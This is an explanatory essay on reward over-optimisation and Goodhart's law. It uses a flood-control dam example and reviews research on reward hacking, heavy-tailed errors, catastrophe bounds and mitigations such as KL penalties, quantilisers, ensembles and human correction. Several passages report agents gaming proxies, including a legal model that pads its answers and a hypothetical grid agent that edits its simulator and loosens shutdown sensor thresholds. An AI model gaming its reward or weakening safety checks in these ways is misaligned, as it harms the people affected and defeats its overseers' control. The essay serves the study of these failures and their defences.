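Even if a desirability model is separate from the agent, safe from tampering and right about 99,999 out of 100,000 plans, the controller can still wreck the town by searching too hard for a high score.

### How a longer search finds the bad plan

Suppose the scores of ordinary release plans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each plan is worth exactly its score. But one plan in 100,000 is a bad plan that the model scores at 10 and that is really worth −100. The planner draws N plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score. Ordinary plans almost never reach 10, so the planner will almost always pick a bad plan if it draws one. The chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.99999ᴺ.

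| Plans compared | Chance of drawing a bad plan | Average score of the chosen plan | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 0.3% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.4 | −6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10.0 | −100 |

The desirability model is the same in every row. As the agent searches more plans, the score keeps rising, but the true value peaks at around 300 plans and then collapses. Testing the model on 1,000 random plans would reveal the problem only 1% of the time.

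This is over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The last two rows of the table show the strong form.

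A small, systematic error can have the same effect as a rare large one. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, considers people who give some credit to a state only because it leads to something good, which confuses reward with value. To put numbers on his example, suppose an agent waits 100 steps on average, passes through an unpleasant intermediate state (−1), reaches a goal (+20) and starts again. Each round trip takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. If the learned score gives the intermediate state +1 because it leads to the goal, staying there for ever scores 1 a step, while the round trip scores about 0.2. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 a step, the lowest possible.

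Similarly, in an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, people preferred clips in which the player climbed a ladder towards a key, and the trained agent stopped at the top of the ladder. If residents at the dam reward lowering the water before a storm, the controller might keep the reservoir low all year.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could never do harm. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises its expected value but lowers the expected true reward. In symbols, with J for a policy's expected total, a hackable pair of rewards has two policies π and π′ such that

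$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Leaving rooms out is harmless here only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the proxy counts.

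No such proxy exists once policies can act at random. A model that scores the flood 60 instead of −1000 still ranks the three dam outcomes correctly, so it would be unhackable if the controller could only choose among guaranteed outcomes. But on the storm morning it would wrongly favour the gamble of holding the water. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Restricting the set to policies that the proxy rates as nearly optimal doesn't help.

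For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that result and extends the impossibility result to planners with imperfect world models. For those planners, it finds no matching guarantee when the list is finite. The reservoir planner could therefore also fail by finding plans whose outcomes the world model predicts too favourably.

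Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which a search for high scores would be unlikely to find. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily lead to bad behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. A proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that some base policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a worse true result than that base policy. In the table's example, random plans' scores and true values have a correlation of 0.94. If the base policy picks a plan at random, which is worth about 0, searching 1,000 plans is wasteful, but only the searches of 10,000 and a million plans count as hacking.

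### Heavy-tailed errors

The harm a strong search does depends partly on how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true value plus an error, U = V + X, and study what happens when developers penalise a policy for moving away from a trusted one. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages over actions the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each action than the trusted policy does, measured here in nats. Choosing the best of 20 random plans gives a divergence of about 2 nats.

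If the true value has no upper limit and the errors in the proxy score are light-tailed and independent of it, relaxing the penalty on divergence from the starting policy eventually produces policies with arbitrarily high true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an enormous proxy score while barely diverging from the starting policy, and their true value is about the same as that policy's.

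Suppose that under the trusted policy one plan in a million has an error of 1,000. A policy that uses such plans 1% of the time raises its average score by 10, and its KL divergence from the trusted policy is about 0.08 nats. Now suppose one plan in a trillion has an error of a million. Using those plans once in 100,000 times also raises the average by 10, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. So the policy can get the same false gain with about 500 times less divergence by exploiting rarer and larger errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, extreme errors become rare so quickly that getting the same gain from larger errors requires more divergence.

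Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models overrated. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those models, but a desirability model that scores floods might behave differently. Errors are also probably not independent of true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which large errors tend to occur where the true goal is small, and lighter tails make the goal fall faster. The dam may resemble this case, since the model is most likely to misjudge strange plans, and most strange changes to a river are bad for the people beside it.

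### Why competence can cause a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to communicate about people's preferences to make a score safe for an extremely capable agent to optimise. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer supplies a proxy score once. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

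They compare this agent with two others. The first follows the best policy anyone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or people's preferences, and they call its average true reward the contemporary value. Their example is an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and does no further harm. The second is fully capable but maximises a score unrelated to what people want, and they call its average true reward the primordial value. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the world into something nobody could live in. The primordial value is typically far lower than the contemporary value, which is why they attribute the danger to competence. They define a catastrophe as performance below a chosen threshold between the two values.

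Their main theorem gives the information the proxy must contain if the capable agent is to stay above that threshold:

$$I(r^{*};\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy r̂ gives about the true reward r*. On the right, V† is the safety threshold, V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. Bern(q) is a coin that lands heads with probability q, and the divergence measures how different the two coins are. Finally, p_att is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried.

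If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the two coins differ by about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is possible only one time in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes gives at most one bit, so the town would need at least 4 million comparisons.

The factor 1/p_att arises because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank enough safe outcomes highly for the agent to reach one it can achieve. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid. Describing one complete outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of them. If the proxy instead counts outages and passed simulation tests, the agent can score well by editing the simulator and loosening the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. The designer could forbid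 both tricks after noticing them, but couldn't list every such trick in advance.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent, so learning that one flood is bad gives no information about the next. What the agent can achieve must also give no information about what people want. Real desirability models generalise from one outcome to another. Marklund and colleagues partly allow for this in a second theorem, where outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The bound has the same form, but p_att becomes the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this chance can still be tiny, using the extreme case of a deterministic environment where either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is.

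That case seems to describe the dam poorly. "The streets are dry and the taps work" covers very many detailed outcomes, and the controller can achieve one of them on almost any day. With p_att near 1, the numbers above require only about 4 bits. The theorem is therefore most worrying for values that don't reduce to a few broad, easily attained conditions. The claim that random behaviour is harmless doesn't fit the dam well either, because an untrained controller connected to the gates could flood the town by accident.

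For systems with much wider influence, the assumptions are more plausible and the warning is more serious. However, the warning applies only when the designer fixes the score in advance and the agent keeps maximising it. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far it applies to systems that developers train for a limited time and then freeze.

### The right amount of capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Let P₀ be a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The limited agent picks the mixture of policies P that maximises

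$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat r]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where λ is the strength of optimisation. They show that for any positive number of bits, however small, there is some proxy within that budget and some λ at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The sets of policies and outcomes must be finite, and some of the uninformed policies must sometimes be better than others.

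The abstract describes this as constraining capabilities by "the right amount" to get valuable outcomes. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy is suitable, and that improvement could be very small. It also doesn't give the engineers a value for λ. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of how the proxy differs from what people want. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Their premise is convincing, but it also makes the limit hard to choose. In the table's example, the best search length is about 300 plans if one plan in 100,000 is bad, about 6 if one in 1,000 is, and about 20,000 if one in 10 million is.

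Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a way to measure how bad a result is, using two reference points. The baseline value V∅ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, which the paper defines as the one with the shortest computer description. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

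$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

Suppose the operators would score 80 on average without the AI, and a valley arranged without regard to anyone's wishes would score −1000. A controller that averages −460 loses half of that 1080-point difference, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that breaks a vase also falls below its baseline, but only slightly.

The researchers illustrate the orthogonal value with the computer game Minecraft. A program that filled a billion cells with random blocks would almost certainly leave no trace of the city the players had built, but it would also be very unlikely to produce the city they would most hate, so the measure distinguishes indifference from malice. This suits the usual worry about AI better than comparing an agent with the best or worst possible result. But V is an average over everything that might happen, so a controller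 that slightly improves most years and has a small chance of destroying the town could still beat the baseline, and the residents would want to know that chance separately.

### What the measurements show

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised policies against those. As a policy's divergence K from the original policy grew, the gold reward at first rose in proportion to √K, then declined. They also varied the amount of training data but didn't find a clear law for its effect.

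Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the average improvement in true reward, Δ, satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

- σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible responses.
- K is the divergence budget in nats, which limits how far the optimised policy can move from the original.
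- M is the number of comparisons in the training data.
- p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The logarithm is natural. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contains no information about the rest, so no method can do better than picking the best of those 2pM. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average.

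With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, 2pM is 6,000 and its logarithm is 8.7. If K is at least 8.7, the bound is √17.4 ≈ 4.2σ. Doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons raises it only to about 4.3σ. With K = 2, the bound is 2σ for either dataset, because the divergence budget is then the tighter limit. Aouad and colleagues recommend making K grow roughly as log(pM), which would allow a search of about 8,000 candidates with the smaller dataset.

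They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model judged between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used each trained proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward across all the search lengths. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but the square root fitted the larger proxies better. The pattern was much the same when random noise reversed about a third of the preferences.

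This is good evidence that extra comparisons of the ordinary kind bring quickly diminishing returns, but it is weaker evidence about disasters. The theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, which leaves out plans worth −100, and the bound limits how much a search can gain but not how much it can lose. The experiments also used a model's preferences instead of people's, and nobody has measured p for a reservoir.

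In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The true reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, but the true reward stayed near zero.

The true reward stayed nearly flat because guessing and giving no answer both score about zero, but the model's performance collapsed. It gave a usable answer 90% of the time before training and 11% afterwards, and its overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that, so responses filled the space and their final answer line was cut off. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. They deliberately chose a crude proxy, so the case shows how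 over-optimisation works but doesn't indicate how often it would happen with a carefully trained model.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers commonly use a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The penalty helps keep the policy where the score is still accurate. Sahoo and Shenk's training included a light KL penalty, but it did not prevent the collapse.

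A KL penalty limits only the average change, so it can allow a rare plan to become 10,000 times more likely, as in the heavy-tailed example. The quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how much more likely each plan can become. The planner takes the top 1% of the trusted policy's plans by score and picks one at random, so no plan becomes more than 100 times more likely. In the table's example, the chance of a bad plan is one in 1,000 and the average true value is about 2.6, as high as with the best search length. If the engineers narrow the choice to the top 0.01%, the chance of a bad plan rises to one in ten.

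Capping the score has a similar effect, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. If a planner examines a million plans but treats all scores above 3 as equal, about 1,350 ordinary plans and 10 bad ones reach the cap. A random pick among them would be bad 0.7% of the time, compared with 97% if the cap were 5.

With all these methods, the town loses the plans that the trusted policy would hardly ever produce, including good ones. Last year's operators, for example, may never have faced a storm like the one now approaching. Distance between policies can also mislead, because changing one gate setting in a year barely changes the controller's actions but could flood the lower town. *Correlated Proxies* suggests instead penalising changes in which states the policy reaches. According to Kwa and colleagues, a KL penalty on states still has the weakness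 with heavy tails.

### Stopping early

Stopping a search or a training run early is easy and saves computation. But the proxy keeps rising, so the engineers can't use it to tell when to stop. They need an independent measure of quality, such as residents' fresh judgements of the plans the controller now prefers. Even with that measure, they may notice a problem late. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

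In the table's example, residents who reviewed 100 plans, each chosen by the planner from a search of 1,000, would miss the problem more than a third of the time. They would be much more likely to see it if they reviewed plans from searches far longer than the controller will ever use. This is practical at the dam because the planner can produce such plans without carrying them out.

### Ensembles and pessimism

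Engineers can also train several desirability models and distrust a plan when the models disagree about it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the models' scores: use the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models give a strange plan scores of 10, 9 and −40. The average is −7 and the lowest score is −40, so either rule rejects the plan. If the scores were 10, 9 and 11, all three rules would probably approve it.

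The method therefore depends on the models making different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments in which cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced over-optimisation. But it also cites a study in which the models' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors, apparently because they all came from the same language model. Training several models costs more, and the town may gain little if they share a base model.

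*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N selection. It adapts a technique that detects unfamiliar inputs by how badly a network predicts them, and lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses. Its theory covers only a simplified model. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that conservative training on fixed data can amplify reward hacking when training continues on the model's own new responses, even though developers expect conservative training to make a model safer.

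Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take the idea furthest. Their idealised agent has a list of world models, each of which predicts rewards as well as observations, and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. It keeps the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best:

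$$\pi=\arg\max_{\pi'}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi'}.$$

Suppose the controller is 99% sure that the dam is sound and gives a 1% chance that it is cracked. Keeping the reservoir full scores 100 if the dam is sound and −1000 if it is cracked, while releasing half the water scores 80 either way. Keeping it full has the higher average score, 89. With β = 0.95, the controller considers only the sound dam and keeps the reservoir full. With β = 0.995, it must also consider the crack, so it releases half the water and gives up 9 points on average.

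Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, who may be a person. The agent hands a decision to the mentor when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own pessimistic estimate. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also proved that, with β high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given class, even if the designers never described that event. These results require the true world to be on the agent's list.

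This guarantee covers even disasters that nobody has thought of, but it applies only to things that have never happened before. If the agent knows that the lower town flooded in 1953, the theorem gives no protection against another flood. The approach also discourages the agent from being the first to do something good. No computer can carry out the full calculation in general, so a real controller would need an approximation, and nobody has yet proved the same result for one.

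### Asking people and updating the score

Everything King Midas touches turns to gold, including his food. Van Roy suggests that the genie could have asked whether the king meant food too. The dam's controller could ask an operator in the same way, which would take a few minutes of the operator's time on an unusual morning. Asking works only if the controller can detect when it is uncertain, and in the table's example the model is wrong with high confidence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a result in which choosing questions by the models' uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random.

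An implausibly high score can be a better reason to ask the operator. In the example, ordinary plans score above 6 about once in a billion, so nearly every plan above 6 in a search of a million would be bad. An operator who reviewed only those plans would have about ten to read, but would still have to recognise what is wrong with them.

Their answers can then improve the score. The catastrophe theorem doesn't cover a score that people keep correcting, and Marklund and colleagues see such corrections as a possible way to reduce risk without giving up capability. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method for which, under its assumptions, optimising the repaired score is guaranteed to do no worse than a reference policy. Returns may also diminish less here than Aouad and colleagues found. Their bound assumes that nobody uses knowledge of the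 rewards to choose which pairs to compare, but these corrections concentrate on the plans that the planner is about to exploit.

Updating requires people to keep supplying judgements, and it gives the controller a chance to influence them. Wang and colleagues add that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Some corrections also come too late. If residents learn what is wrong with a plan only when water reaches the lower town, the score will improve only after the houses have flooded. The engineers would therefore have to collect most corrections from simulated plans, and let the controller use a longer search only after residents had reviewed the plans it found.
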